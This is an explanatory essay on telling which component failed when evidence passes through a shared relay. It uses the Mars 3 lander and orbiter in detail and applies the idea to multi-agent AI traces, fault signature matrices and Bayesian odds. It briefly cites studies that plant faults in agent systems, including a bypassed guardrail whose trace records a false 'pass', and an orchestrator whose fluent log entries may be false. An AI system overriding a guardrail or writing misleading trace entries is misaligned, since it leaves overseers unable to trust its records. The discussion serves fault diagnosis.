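# Finding which component failed when both report through one link: the Mars 3 lander and multi-component AI systems

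## The Mars 3 landing and the question of which part failed

Mars 3 was a Soviet spacecraft that reached Mars on 2 December 1971. It had an orbiter and a lander, which was to take pictures and measurements on the surface. The lander was the first craft to come down intact on Mars, but it fell silent almost immediately after switching on its cameras and radio. All its data had travelled to Earth through the orbiter, so a fault in either craft could have caused the silence. More than forty years later, Sky & Telescope's *Has the Mars 3 Lander Been Found?* still described it as unclear whether the lander or the orbiter's radio relay had failed.

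The same difficulty arises in any system where evidence about two parts reaches the investigator by one path. If the evidence stops or looks wrong, the fault may be in the part that was reporting or in the part that relayed the report. AI systems made up of several models can have this problem too. Mars 3 is a convenient case for learning the terms because it had few parts and engineers have reconstructed in some detail the path its signal took to Earth.

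### The orbiter and the lander

Perminov, a leading designer of Mars and Venus spacecraft at the Lavochkin design bureau, gives an insider's account of the mission in *The Difficult Road to Mars* (1999). The bureau prepared three craft for launch in May 1971. The first, an orbiter without a lander, never left Earth orbit. Mars 2 and Mars 3 had the same design, an orbiter carrying a lander. Mars 3 weighed 4,650 kilograms, including about 1,000 for the lander. The capsule that was to work on the surface weighed 358 kilograms and carried two cameras, instruments for pressure, temperature and wind, spectrometers for the soil, and a small device on skis that could move up to 15 metres away on a cable.

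In the weeks before the two craft arrived, the largest dust storm astronomers had yet recorded covered all of Mars. Mars 2 arrived first, in late November, and its lander crashed.

On 2 December the Mars 3 orbiter released its lander. According to Perminov, the lander entered the atmosphere 4 hours and 35 minutes later, and the descent took only minutes. NASA's *Beyond Earth* (2018), a chronicle of deep-space missions, puts the separation at 09:14 and the landing at 13:47 Universal Time, which is nearly the same interval.

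The descent ran automatically. The lander was designed to enter the atmosphere at 5,800 metres per second and slow down behind a braking cone, then under a parachute. Between 16 and 30 metres above the ground, a radar altimeter would fire a last engine. The capsule would then fall the rest of the way wrapped in thick foam plastic. Fifteen seconds after impact, a timer would start inflating a bag to throw off the capsule's outer cover. Four petals would then open and push the capsule upright, the antennas would spring out, and the timer would start the transmitters and the cameras.

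Meanwhile, as the orbiter braked into orbit, its control system stopped the engine at the wrong moment and left the craft on an orbit of 12 days and 19 hours instead of the planned 25 hours. The lander's batteries could last two or three days. They were flat by the time the orbiter came round again, so the second communication session never took place. All the evidence from the lander's transmissions after touchdown therefore comes from one session.

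### The path from the cameras to Earth

Gektin and Kostachuk (2024), in *Analysis and Procession of Signals Received from the Lander*, give the fullest account of how the data travelled. They work for Russian Space Systems and drew on a surviving volume of the project's design documents and on prints of the signals.

The path began with two panoramic cameras of the type that the Soviet Lunokhod rovers used on the Moon. A moving mirror in each camera scanned the scene line by line. As the mirror swung back after each line, the camera sent a short pattern of stripes whose width indicated how much light was coming in, so the signal carried a measurement of the camera's input along with the picture.

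Sources had disagreed about whether one or both of the lander's cameras were working, and some held that a single camera's picture had been sent twice. The design document shows that the timer was meant to switch on both cameras together with the transmitters, and that each camera's signal was to go out on its own frequency. Perminov likewise describes two independent radio channels to the orbiter, with a data rate of 72,000 bits per second. Each transmission cycle was to include 4 minutes and 22 seconds of pictures, followed by 12 seconds of readings from the scientific instruments. The picture broke off long before the first of these readings was due.

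The orbiter's receiving equipment picked up the signals on both frequencies, and the orbiter recorded them on magnetic tape instead of relaying them to Earth live. It played the tape back in later sessions, at a quarter of the recording speed to reduce errors.

Playback depended on many systems outside the lander. The orbiter had to hold steady on all three axes to keep its narrow-beam, high-gain dish antenna pointed at Earth, and for that it needed a clear view of the Sun and a star. Perminov recalls that controllers opened the cover of the star sensor after the braking engine's exhaust should have dispersed, and that the craft lost its stabilisation within minutes because dirt had settled on the window of the Sun sensor. They waited an hour and opened the cover of a second star sensor, and the craft held steady. The orbiter's centimetre-band transmitters had been useless since June, so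 it sent the recording through its decimetre-band transmitters, which had also failed in June but which engineers had managed to restore. On the ground, a machine printed the signal line by line on photographic film.

The Mars 3 lander had two cameras and transmitted on two frequencies, but both signals depended on the orbiter's receiving equipment, its tape and its playback to Earth. For Mars 3, "one link" means this shared path through the orbiter, not a single transmitter on the lander. With two signals, engineers could have seen that one camera or transmitter had failed while the other kept working, but they had no independent way to check the orbiter. Both signals would have stopped together whether the lander lost power or the tape recorder stopped.

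In the usual short account, the lander spent about 90 seconds after touchdown unfolding itself and then began to send a picture, although the clock times in NASA's chronicle imply a gap of three and a half minutes. When the playback reached Earth, the engineer at the display asked for the signal to be turned down because it was too strong. The display showed a grey background without detail. The image vanished after 14.5 seconds, according to Perminov, though other estimates run to more than a minute. The signal from the second camera ended in the same way. JPL's *NASA Mars Orbiter Images May Show 1971 Soviet Lander* (2013) gives the cause as unknown.

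The controllers were watching a recording. By the time they saw the signal stop, they could not query the lander or command the orbiter to try receiving the signal again while the lander still had power.

### Detection, attribution and root cause

Finding out what went wrong can mean three things. *Detection* is noticing that something has failed. *Attribution* is deciding which component's fault produced the failure, where a *component* is any part of the system that can fail on its own. Finding the *root cause* is learning the physical or human reason for that fault.

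The loss of the first craft of 1971 shows all three in order. According to Perminov, detection came from a ship in the Gulf of Guinea, which saw no sign that the upper stage had fired its engine to leave Earth orbit. Telemetry, the measurements that a craft sends about itself, then reached a station in Crimea and showed that the engine had never received a command to start, which moved suspicion from the engine to the commands. An analysis found that the root cause was an operator entering an eight-digit code in reverse order. In NASA's chronicle, someone instead set the ignition timer to 150 hours when it should have been 1.5. The two accounts differ on the root cause but agree on the attribution, since in both the engine was sound and its instructions were wrong.

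Investigators can also narrow down where a fault lies without finding its cause. When the centimetre-band transmitters on Mars 2 and Mars 3 went quiet in June, telemetry indicated that they had switched on and were working, yet no signal arrived. A radiation sensor at the antenna's mirror registered nothing. If the sensor was sound, the fault lay between the transmitters and the mirror. The engineers wondered whether sunlight had melted part of the antenna, but their calculations did not support this, and Perminov says they never found an explanation. On later craft they put a cloth tent over the mirror and the same antennas worked perfectly, so the tent may have fixed the problem.

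Mars 2 adds a complication, because someone who looked only at where the damage occurred would have blamed the wrong component. The lander hit the ground before its parachute could open, but the fault was in the onboard computer that had set up the descent. The computer's program was written on the assumption that a course correction would be needed. The spacecraft was already very close to its intended course, and the program sent the lander in far too steeply. The engineers had run out of time to test the program for the case where the real and calculated trajectories coincided.

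It was easy to tell that something had failed on Mars 3, but hard to tell which part. The Planetary Society's *Russia's Mars 3 lander maybe found by Russian amateurs* points out that the lander could not have broadcast unless its antennas had opened. By the same reasoning, the orbiter's receiving equipment and recorder must have been working during the seconds the signal lasted. Receiving a signal is evidence that every part along its path is working, but when the signal stops, any of those parts may have failed.

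Accounts of Mars 3 often skip the step of establishing which component failed. The best-known explanation, that the dust storm set off an electrical discharge which disabled the lander, proposes a root cause on the assumption that the lander failed.

A *relay* is a component that receives another component's data and passes it on, as the Mars 3 orbiter did for the lander. A *shared link* is a path that the evidence about two or more components must pass through to reach the investigator. The orbiter's playback was a shared link because it carried all the available evidence about both the lander and how the orbiter had received and recorded the lander's signal. This made the failure hard to attribute, since the evidence came from the orbiter, which might itself have been at fault.

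A *diagnostic channel* is a path that carries evidence about a component's condition, whether or not it also carries the component's work. The radiation sensor at the antenna served only as a diagnostic channel. The lander's picture signal was the product the mission existed to deliver, but its strength, stripes and sudden end were also the main evidence about the lander's health. What counts as a component depends on the question. For some purposes, the orbiter can be treated as one component. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat would need to treat the receiving equipment, the tape recorder and the playback transmitter as separate components and have evidence about each.

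An AI system can have the same structure. Suppose a company uses one to prepare market reports. An *orchestrator*, which is a model or program that assigns work to other agents and collects their results, asks one agent to search for sales figures and another to do the arithmetic. An agent here is a model that can act through tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. The only *trace* of the run, meaning the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and tool calls, is written by the orchestrator. The finished report lacks a figure, and the trace says that the search agent returned nothing. That may be true, or the agent may have returned the figure and the orchestrator dropped it, cut the message short or wrote the entry wrongly. Like the orbiter, the orchestrator is a relay that may itself have failed, and its record is the only evidence. A second search agent would help about as much as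 the lander's second camera did. It might show that one agent had failed while the other had not, but its results would reach the investigator through the same orchestrator, unless the agents or their tools kept their own logs. The AI case is worse in one respect. The orbiter's tape stored a copy of the radio signal, including the noise, whereas an orchestrator that is a language model may summarise what it received in its own words, so an entry can be fluent and look complete but still be false.

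## What the surviving Mars 3 evidence supports

The only surviving evidence about the loss is an engineer's memoir, two photographic prints, one frame of a television film and part of the design documentation. Gektin and Kostachuk found no recordings of the signal in the archive and could not get them from the organisations that might still hold copies. They worked from scans of the prints kept by Arnold Selivanov, who created the cameras. The archive also lacks the volume of the project's design that covered the lander.

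Perminov published the memoir 28 years after the landing, and Soviet publications from the time add little to it. Heil (2020), in *The Soviet Mars Shot That Almost Everyone Forgot*, reports that Soviet scientists judged the picture to contain no information and that the public did not see it until the late 1980s. Official descriptions also left out the small vehicle on skis for nearly twenty years, according to Anderson (1990), in *The First Rover on Mars*. So if the Soviet publications do not mention a fault in the orbiter, that is only weak evidence that there was none.

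### How long the signal lasted

For the length of the transmission, Perminov gives 14.5 seconds, Anderson gives 20, and another source that Gektin and Kostachuk cite gives 40. Each camera sent four lines a second, and the prints show 77 lines from camera 1 and 78 from camera 2, which makes 19.25 and 19.5 seconds of picture.

Perminov's lower figure of 14.5 seconds may refer to only part of this. The first lines from camera 2 are badly overexposed, and Gektin and Kostachuk kept only the 59 usable lines when they restored the image. Those lines took 14.75 seconds to send, which is close to Perminov's figure, though he does not explain its source. If he timed it at the display, he must have converted it, because the orbiter played its tape at a quarter of the recording speed and the engineers would have seen only 14 or 15 lines in 14.5 seconds of playback.

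The longest estimate depends on a frame from the BBC film *The Planets* (1999). The frame shows the signal from camera 2 with a noise-like stretch before the picture and a nearly black stretch after it. The image is too poor to count all the lines, so Gektin and Kostachuk scaled it against the print and estimated that the signal lasted at least 62 seconds, about 42 of which are not picture. They have no equivalent frame for camera 1.

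### Whether the two signals stopped together

According to Perminov, the two cameras failed within a hundredth of a second of each other, and the engineers could not explain why. If he is right, the failure was almost certainly a *common-cause fault*, in which one event or defect disables several components or channels together. Two cameras or two transmitters are very unlikely to break independently at the same moment. The fault could have been in either the lander or the orbiter.

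The prints cannot confirm the interval of a hundredth of a second. Counting lines is too coarse, because one line lasts 0.25 seconds, 25 times as long as the interval. The point within a line where each signal broke off would be precise enough in principle, since a line held 500 picture elements and a hundredth of a second would cover about 20 of them. But an investigator would also need to know when each camera started its last line. The prints have no common clock, and nothing shows that the two scanning mirrors moved in step.

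The film frame also continues beyond the end of the print from camera 2, so the edge of the print does not mark the end of the signal. The one-line difference between the two prints may only reflect how someone trimmed them. Perminov's figure must have come from some other measurement, perhaps of the tape.

The argument for a common cause would be nearly as strong even if the signals had stopped a second apart. It does require that they stopped close together, and the main evidence for that is Perminov's memory.

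### What the near-black stretch shows

Gektin and Kostachuk treat all 62 seconds as time during which the lander was transmitting. They add that the black may have continued for an unknown time after the frame ends. If they are right, the lander sent a black picture and the orbiter recorded it, so the transmitter, the receiver and the tape recorder were all still working after the image had vanished. The fault would then be in the cameras or whatever supplied them, not in the orbiter.

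The argument that the camera produced the noise-like opening relies on the design document, in which the lander's timer switches on the cameras and transmitters together. On this account, the opening cannot be stray noise from before the cameras started, and the signal was modulated correctly, since the ground equipment could receive and print it. But this is an inference from the planned sequence, and the lander's plan does not specify when the orbiter's recorder started. The orbiter might well have started recording early while waiting for the lander, in which case the opening could be a recording of an empty channel.

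The black ending could be a lost signal, if the loss left the printing head dark. The machine on the ground printed the signal by shining light onto photographic film, and the gaps between the lines, where no light fell, came out black. Gektin and Kostachuk use these black gaps to work out that the print from camera 1 is a negative. They do not describe the equipment that would determine how a lost signal printed. Some receivers put out noise when a signal disappears, which would print as speckle. Others go quiet, and a recorder that stops leaves nothing on the tape to play back.

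It helps to consider the opening and the ending together:

- Suppose the opening is noise from an empty channel. The black ending then looks different from an empty channel, which is some evidence that the transmitter was still on, although a stopped recorder could explain it too. But the opening no longer counts as transmission time, so the total falls below 62 seconds.
- Suppose instead that the camera produced the opening. Then nothing in the frame shows what an empty channel looked like, and the black ending may be one.

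On either reading, at least one part of the 62 seconds is in doubt. The firm minimum is the 19.5 seconds of picture.

Each camera sent stripes between lines to report the light level. Stripes continuing through the black stretch would have shown that the camera was still running and that the orbiter was still recording its signal. The print from camera 1 has clear stripes throughout, but no record survives of what followed its picture. Such a record does survive for camera 2, but that camera's stripes disappear soon after the start. Gektin and Kostachuk think this is because one camera had a yellow-green filter that let through at most a twentieth as much light as the other's orange one. With so little light, the stripes would be missing from the black stretch whether or not the camera was still running.

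### Signs of trouble before the picture ended

The changes in brightness in the prints are a better clue about the lander. Each camera had an automatic control that averaged the brightness of its output over several seconds. If the average rose above a threshold, equivalent to about 500 lux on the scene, the control lowered the voltage on the photomultiplier, the tube that detected the light. When the average fell below the threshold, the control switched off.

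Gektin and Kostachuk reconstruct the following sequence:

1. The cameras and transmitters switch on, but the signal has only one or two brightness levels where it should have 64. Some part of the camera may not have started, or its voltage may be too low.
2. An electrical event of some kind brings the cameras into normal operation, with too much voltage on the photomultipliers. The picture is far too bright.
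3. The control in camera 1 reduces the brightness. The excess then fades by itself, but the control is working from an average of the last few seconds and keeps turning the signal down until it is darker than normal. The signal from camera 2 simply weakens.
4. The average in camera 1 drops below the threshold, the control switches off, and the brightness jumps back to normal.
5. Both pictures continue normally for a short time and then end.

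If this is right, the early trouble was on the lander, because a fault in the orbiter could have changed the brightness of the recording but could not have made a control loop inside the camera overshoot and then switch off. Both cameras' output was too bright at the same time, so the cause was probably something they shared, such as their power supply. Gektin and Kostachuk also consider glare from the surface but think it much less likely.

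This interpretation is uncertain because the first step is visible only in the film frame, and there was no such step if the noise-like opening came from an empty channel. The rest relies on old prints whose brightness may have changed on the ground. Perminov places the engineer's request to turn down the signal before the picture data began, but if he has the order wrong, that adjustment could have caused some of the fading.

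Even so, the cameras' bad start makes a lander fault more plausible than it would be if the lander had worked perfectly until the end. But the bad start and the loss may have had different causes.

### The orbiter as a suspect

In his passage on the loss, Perminov asks why two cameras using independent radio bands went silent together, then discusses a discharge at the lander. He does not suggest there that the relay failed. The theories Heil collects are also all about the lander: the storm damaged its electrical system, something hit it, or the wind blew it over. JPL does not say which craft failed. Later general accounts of the mission include doubt about the orbiter's relay, but it is unclear who first raised it.

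No account of the mission reports a specific fault in the orbiter's receiving equipment on 2 December. The shared link is the reason to suspect one, because a single recorder stopping would be a very simple explanation for both signals ending at the same time.

The orbiter's tape playback and decimetre-band transmitters can be ruled out as the cause, because they got the recording to Earth. According to Perminov, the same band then carried all the scientific data from the two orbiters for the eight months that they worked. But this later success did not test the equipment that received the lander's signal, because after 2 December there was no working lander on Mars to transmit to it.

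Controllers could have checked for a playback fault by playing the tape more than once. If the picture stopped at the same line every time, the break was already on the tape, and if it stopped at different lines, the playback was at fault. Perminov does not mention such a comparison.

The orbiters' radios had failed before. On the night before 25 June 1971, controllers lost contact with both Mars 2 and Mars 3. On each craft, the main decimetre-band transmitter failed first, and the duplicate worked for a while before failing too. Controllers then tried the centimetre-band transmitters but received no signal from them, despite healthy telemetry. Engineers flew to the control centre in Crimea and found nothing abnormal in the telemetry from earlier sessions. On their second night there, they found operating conditions in which the duplicate decimetre transmitters worked without errors, and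 they got the main ones working for limited periods.

Identical failures on two craft suggest a design defect or a flight condition that affected both, and a duplicate offers little protection against either. The centimetre-band failure also shows that telemetry can correctly report a working transmitter while the signal is lost further along. Even if the orbiter had reported a healthy receiver in December, that would not have ruled out a fault elsewhere on the path to the tape.

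But the June failures were in the equipment that sent data to Earth, and separate equipment received the lander's signals. So although the failures are a reason not to assume that the orbiter's radio was reliable, they are not evidence that its receiver failed six months later.

### The discharge hypothesis

The idea that electricity in the dust storm silenced the lander comes from a story that Perminov heard later. He writes that during the Second World War, British radio operators' transmitters malfunctioned in a dust storm in the desert of Lebanon because of a coronal discharge. A *coronal*, or corona, discharge is a weak flow of electricity through the gas around a conductor, usually near a sharp point, where the electric field is strong enough to ionise the gas. Perminov gives no source for the story and does not say whether the transmitters recovered. He acknowledges that Mars has finer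 dust, drier air and much lower pressure, and he offers the discharge only as a possibility.

The low pressure makes the idea more plausible. A gas breaks down electrically when free electrons gain enough energy between collisions to knock more electrons out of the molecules they hit. In a thin gas, electrons travel further between collisions, so a weaker field is enough. If the gas is too thin for the gap, though, electrons cross it with few collisions and breakdown becomes harder again. Under Paschen's law, the breakdown voltage therefore has a minimum, and it depends on the pressure multiplied by the width of the gap. For carbon dioxide at 6 millibars, about the surface pressure on Mars, the minimum is a little under 500 volts across a gap of around a millimetre. Photomultipliers normally run at higher voltages than that, so poorly insulated camera electronics could have arced on Mars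 even without the dust.

Engineers on the American Viking landers tested for this kind of risk by filling a chamber with argon, a gas that encourages corona and arcing, according to a history of the project by NASA (2023). Early data from the Soviet probes had suggested that argon might make up as much as 30 per cent of the Martian atmosphere. Viking later found about 1.5 per cent.

The Soviet engineers also tested their lander at low pressure. Perminov reports that it spent 25 hours in a chamber at 6 millibars, in an airflow of 25 metres per second, and completed the whole test programme without a failure. This counts against a simple insulation fault in the design. But he does not mention dust in the chamber or make clear whether the transmitters were running at that pressure.

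In *Search for in situ signatures of electric activity on Mars*, Chide, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) reported the first direct detection of a triboelectric discharge in Martian dust, caused by grains that charge each other as they collide. The microphone on NASA's Perseverance rover recorded it. From this they concluded that the electric field inside a dust devil can reach 25 kilovolts per metre, the level at which they expected the Martian atmosphere to break down. Air at sea level on Earth withstands a field roughly 100 times as strong.

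The full study appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. *Electric discharges detected on Mars for the first time* (2025), a press release from the French national research organisation CNRS, says the microphone recorded more than 30 hours of sound in total. Astronomy's *Perseverance captures the sound of lightning on Mars* (2025) reports that the team found 55 discharges in over 28 hours of those recordings, most of them during dust storms or dust devils. The strongest signals came as two dust devils passed over the rover. The sparks were a few centimetres long, and Space Daily (2025) compares them to the small static shocks people get in dry weather.

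Perminov was right that Martian dust can produce electrical discharges, but it is less clear whether they can disable a lander. Perseverance recorded small sparks and kept working. A spark of that size can upset unprotected electronics, but to stop both of Mars 3's signals, it would have had to reach something they both depended on.

The storm of 1971 was also much larger than a dust devil. *Global evolution of electric fields during planet encircling dust storms on Mars* (Taxis, Gkouvelis and colleagues, 2026) used a climate model of the global storm of 2018 to work out how often grains would collide and how quickly their charge would leak away. Fields near the surface mostly reached 100 to 1,000 volts per metre, well below breakdown, with peaks of several tens of thousands. Most discharges in the model were weak. They were most frequent at low to middle southern latitudes, and Mars 3 landed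 at 45 degrees south.

Mars 3 landed in daylight, which was less favourable to a discharge because sunlight can make the air more conductive. Charge leaks away through the air in a time τ = ε₀/σ, where ε₀ is the permittivity of free space and σ is the conductivity of the air. At a conductivity of 10⁻¹⁴ siemens per metre, which is possible in thick dust, τ is about 15 minutes and charge can build up. In strong sunlight the conductivity may rise to 10⁻⁹, and τ falls to about a hundredth of a second. Gektin and Kostachuk estimate about 480 lux at the site, similar to a well-lit office. The storm was blocking much of the sunlight and the dust was absorbing ions, so the conductivity may have been anywhere between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁹.

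The model cannot establish what happened at one lander. Its grid squares are about 110 kilometres across, far too large to resolve a gust or a dust devil. It also does not include a metal object with raised antennas, which would strengthen the electric field nearby.

The silence after the picture stopped also limits what kind of discharge it could have been. Gektin and Kostachuk estimate that the orbiter had between 11 and 16 minutes to receive the lander's data, or less if hills on the horizon blocked the signal. Most of this time remained when the picture stopped. If a corona had only interrupted the transmission, the signal might have returned, and nobody reports that it did. A discharge would therefore need to have caused lasting damage or continued for several minutes. An earlier study that Gektin and Kostachuk cite found bursts of interference in the recorded signal. Sparks could have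 caused them, but so could ordinary noise in the radio link or on the tape.

### Weighing the explanations

Wind is much easier to rule out than the discharge. At 6 millibars, the air has a density of roughly 0.015 kilograms per cubic metre, about one eightieth of Earth's. A wind of 100 metres per second, far stronger than in the chamber test, would push on a capsule 1.2 metres across with roughly 85 newtons, while the 358-kilogram capsule weighed about 1,330 newtons on Mars. The open petals would have caught more wind, but they also gave the capsule a wider base. Air this thin also could not have thrown a heavy object at the capsule.

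The restored images are further evidence against a fall. Gektin and Kostachuk infer that the lander was leaning 15 to 20 degrees, and they rule out the possibility that it was on its side while the cameras were working. The restoration depends on several assumptions, including a fast scanning mode they could not confirm from the documents, so the calculation of the wind's force is the stronger argument.

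The table compares each explanation with the two interpretations of the near-black stretch, because this evidence could help most in telling whether the lander or the orbiter failed.

| Explanation | If the lander was still sending a black picture | If the signal had gone | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in one camera | Does not explain the loss of the other picture | Does not explain it | Perminov recalls both failing together |
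| Fault in a power supply shared by the cameras | Fits, if the transmitters still had power | Fits, if the transmitters lost power too | Cameras apparently started up badly and were too bright |
| Transmitter fault | Ruled out | Fits if it affected both transmitters or a part they shared | None specific to the transmitters |
| Discharge at the lander | Fits if it disabled the cameras and spared the transmitters | Fits if the damage lasted | Martian dust does produce sparks, but the recorded ones are small |
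| Fault in the orbiter's receiver or recorder | Ruled out as the cause of the lost picture | Fits, and a single recorder would explain the timing | No report of a fault, and no later test of the receiver |
| Toppling by wind | Possible only if the cameras ended up facing something dark | Possible only if the fall cut off the signal | Wind far too weak, and lander apparently upright |

A fault in the lander's electrical supply has the most evidence behind it, because the cameras seem to have had electrical trouble from the start. It also fits both readings of the black stretch. A discharge could have caused the fault, or the supply could have failed for some ordinary reason. But if the black stretch was a lost signal, a fault in the orbiter's recorder would explain the ending just as well. The lander is therefore more likely to have failed, but the evidence doesn't rule out the orbiter.

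### Why later evidence did not settle it

A second communication session could have helped. The planned orbit would have given the two craft a little over 30 minutes of contact while the lander still had power, but the orbiter actually returned more than a week after the lander's batteries had run out.

A signal during the session would have shown that the lander had survived, and made a temporary fault in the orbiter's reception much more likely. If none had arrived, the engineers would still have needed another receiver to tell whether the lander or the orbiter's receiver had failed. The Mars 2 orbiter, which had the same design, was already circling the planet every 18 hours, but Perminov does not mention any attempt to use it. It would have needed to pass within range while the lander's timer had the transmitters switched on.

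The most recent physical evidence comes from orbit. NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter photographed the predicted landing site in 2007, and on 31 December 2012 Russian enthusiasts searching the image found four objects that resembled hardware from Mars 3. According to JPL, one is a bright patch 7.5 metres across that could be the parachute, which would measure 11 metres if fully spread out. Another is the right size for the braking engine, and a line beside it could be the chain that joined it to the lander. The other two could be the heat shield and the lander with its four petals open. A second image in March 2013 showed the same objects, though the camera's principal investigator said other explanations remained possible.

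If the identification is correct, the images confirm that the landing sequence worked, which the transmission had already implied. They also make it less likely that the lander broke up or landed far from its expected position. But each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground, so the capsule is only about four pixels wide, and the images cannot show a burnt-out circuit. Because they show only the ground, they also cannot show whether a tape recorder in orbit stopped in 1971.

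## Checking whether the observations can separate the suspects

Anyone who listed the possible faults and what each would change in a picture of the ground could have predicted that images of the landing site would not show which craft had failed. Such a list is worth making before arguing about causes, because it sometimes shows that the available evidence cannot settle the argument and usually shows what kind of evidence could.

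### The fault signature matrix

Engineers set the list out as a *fault signature matrix*, with a row for each possible fault and a column for each observation. A 1 means the fault would produce the symptom in that column, and a 0 means it would not. The row of 1s and 0s is the fault's *signature*. Some engineers swap the rows and columns, as in the *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017).

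The matrix below is invented. It describes a lander that reports through a relay, as Mars 3 did, but adds two observations that the Mars 3 engineers lacked: a self-test of the relay's receiver and a second receiver that listens for the lander. Each sends its results to the investigator by a separate path.

| Fault | Camera 1 picture lost | Camera 2 picture lost | Relay fails self-test | Second receiver hears nothing |
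|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera 1 fails | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lander loses power | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Relay's receiver fails | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One event disables lander and relay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With only the two camera columns, engineers can tell a fault in camera 1 from the rest, but they cannot tell the faults in the last three rows apart, because those rows all read 1, 1. Faults with identical signatures form an *ambiguity group*. Simpson and Sheppard (1992), in *Integrated Diagnostics*, point out that no combination of the existing tests can separate them. Repeating a test does not help either, because listening for the pictures a hundred more times would add a hundred more 1s to each of the three rows.

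The self-test separates the lander's power failure from the other two suspects. It can't separate the relay fault from the common cause, because the relay is out of action in both, so the second receiver is needed to tell them apart. The second receiver would not be enough by itself, because it picks up no signal whether the lander alone has failed or both craft have.

The entries have to describe what reaches the investigator, not what happens on the spacecraft. Suppose the relay could report its self-test only by attaching the result to the lander's picture data. Once the pictures stop, no result arrives under any of the last three faults. The self-test column then has the same entry in all three rows, so it can't help the investigator choose between those faults, however accurate the self-test is.

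Real systems often have large ambiguity groups. Simpson and Sheppard analysed an antitank missile launcher with 20 sources of test information and 26 possible conclusions, one of which was that nothing was wrong. Only 10 of the 26 had a signature of their own, and the other 16 fell into six ambiguity groups. A fault in the guidance output had the same signature as a healthy launcher, a row of zeros, so every test would have missed it. Four parts of the error-correction circuit also shared a signature because they formed a feedback loop, and a fault in any one would have upset every test on the loop. AI agents that revise each other's drafts form a similar loop.

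In a follow-up, *Applying Testability Analysis for Integrated Diagnostics*, Sheppard and Simpson (1992) tried to repair the launcher's design on paper. They wanted to know which replaceable unit had failed, since a mechanic swaps the whole unit. At first, 38 per cent of the conclusions identified a single unit. Tests on every unit's outputs raised this to 65 per cent, and two tests on the launcher's inputs raised it to as much as 85 per cent. To reach 100 per cent, they had to add tests that ran with the feedback loop broken. By then they had added 23 tests, more than the launcher had to begin with. Many gave the same information, so they started removing duplicates.

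*Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020) describes an engine with a problem closer to that of Mars 3. The observations are residuals, the differences between what a sensor measures and what a model of the engine predicts. In the published matrix, a fault in the airflow at the air filter and a fault in the sensor that measures this airflow trigger the same one of the original seven residuals. An investigator with only those seven could not tell whether the component or the report about it was bad. One of the added residuals separates the two faults because it responds to the sensor fault but not to the airflow fault. Two other faults trigger all ten residuals in the matrix, so the added residuals do not separate them.

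So far each row has stood for a single event. If two independent faults occur together, their combined signature usually has a 1 wherever either row has a 1. Two broken cameras would give 1, 1, 0, 0 in the invented matrix, because the second receiver would still pick up the lander's transmitters. Without the last column, two broken cameras would have the same signature as a power failure.

Backup equipment breaks this rule, as Pattipati, Patterson-Hine and Iverson explain in *Multiple Fault Isolation in Redundant Systems* (1997). If a craft has a main transmitter and a duplicate, losing either one alone may cause no symptom, so merging their rows gives all zeros. But losing both silences the craft, so the double failure needs its own row.

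### Faults that leave no trace

A 1 in the matrix means that a fault in the component should produce the symptom, but a broken component shows its fault only when something uses it. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable?*, measured this effect in a simulated agent that set hotel prices according to the time, the rooms left and the state of the market. They divided its pricing policy into 24 components and ran it under three levels of demand, which made 72 combinations. In 17 of these, the agent used the component too rarely in fault-free runs to give a fair basis for comparison. Zhu and Chang's method abstains in such cases instead of reporting that the component is healthy.

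They then planted faults in the remaining combinations by shifting some of the prices one step up or down. Detection depended on how much of the agent's normal activity passed through the altered prices. When the share was about 15 per cent, the method detected none of the faults in the 54 combinations that passed a further check on the data. At about half, it detected 35 or 37, depending on how they chose the prices to alter. At about 95 per cent, it detected all 54. The test used one simulator and one kind of fault, so the percentages will not carry over to other agents. But an investigator who reads "no sign of a fault in the search tool" in a trace should still check that the agent used the search tool.

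Zhu and Chang originally meant to show that a better search algorithm would find the faulty component more reliably, but in 12 trial scenarios, an exact algorithm and a much simpler one chose the same suspects every time. Each probe had targeted one component, so the evidence contained the answer before either algorithm ran. If it hadn't, no algorithm would have helped.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, came close to building a signature matrix for AI systems. They planted ten types of fault in five systems of cooperating agents and listed the signal each type should leave in the trace. A broken tool leaves an error in its own entry, and a slow one leaves a delay of about 15 seconds. A call sent to the wrong tool can look normal to anyone who does not know which tool the agent should have called. The hardest case was a bypassed guardrail, where the fault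 overrides a check that should have blocked a request and the trace records an ordinary "pass".

Language models then tried to name the fault from a single trace. The strongest, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right type first in 24.8 per cent of the faulty cases, compared with about 9 per cent for guessing. Its top three guesses included an agent stuck repeating a call in only 2 of 25 cases, although a better model could have found the repetition, since the trace showed at least three calls to the same tool with the same input. They included the bypassed guardrail in only 1 of 25 cases, but the forged "pass" in those traces could not be told from a genuine one without knowing that the guardrail should have refused the request.

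Zhang and colleagues also gave some of the models a fault-free trace of the same task for comparison. For one model, this raised recognition of oversized tool responses by 55 percentage points. It did not improve recognition of the guardrail fault, because the fault-free trace also recorded a "pass". A second trace adds information only about faults that would make the two traces differ.

### From signatures to odds

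Faults in the same ambiguity group need not be equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the right way to combine how likely they were to begin with and what the evidence adds. For two suspects, a lander fault L and a relay fault R, and a piece of evidence E, the rule is

P(L | E) / P(R | E) = P(L) / P(R) × P(E | L) / P(E | R)

The left side is the *posterior odds*, or how many times more likely L is than R given the evidence. The *prior odds*, P(L) / P(R), are the same ratio before the evidence. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more probable the evidence would be under L than under R.

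If each fault was certain to cause silence, the likelihood ratio of silence is 1, so observing it doesn't change the odds between them. Someone who thought lander faults twice as common as relay faults before the mission should still think so afterwards, and someone who thought the reverse should also keep their view. The silence supports neither view, though both people may feel that it supports theirs.

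In an invented example, a lander has gone silent. The chances are 60 per cent that only the lander failed, 30 per cent that only the relay failed and 10 per cent that a common cause disabled both. Engineers run a self-test on the relay, which a healthy relay passes 95 per cent of the time and a disabled one 5 per cent.

We update the chances after a pass by multiplying each by the probability of a pass under that explanation. This gives 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.570 for the lander, 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 for the relay and 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 for the common cause. The products add up to 0.590, and dividing each by this total gives the updated chances. The calculation for a fail works the same way.

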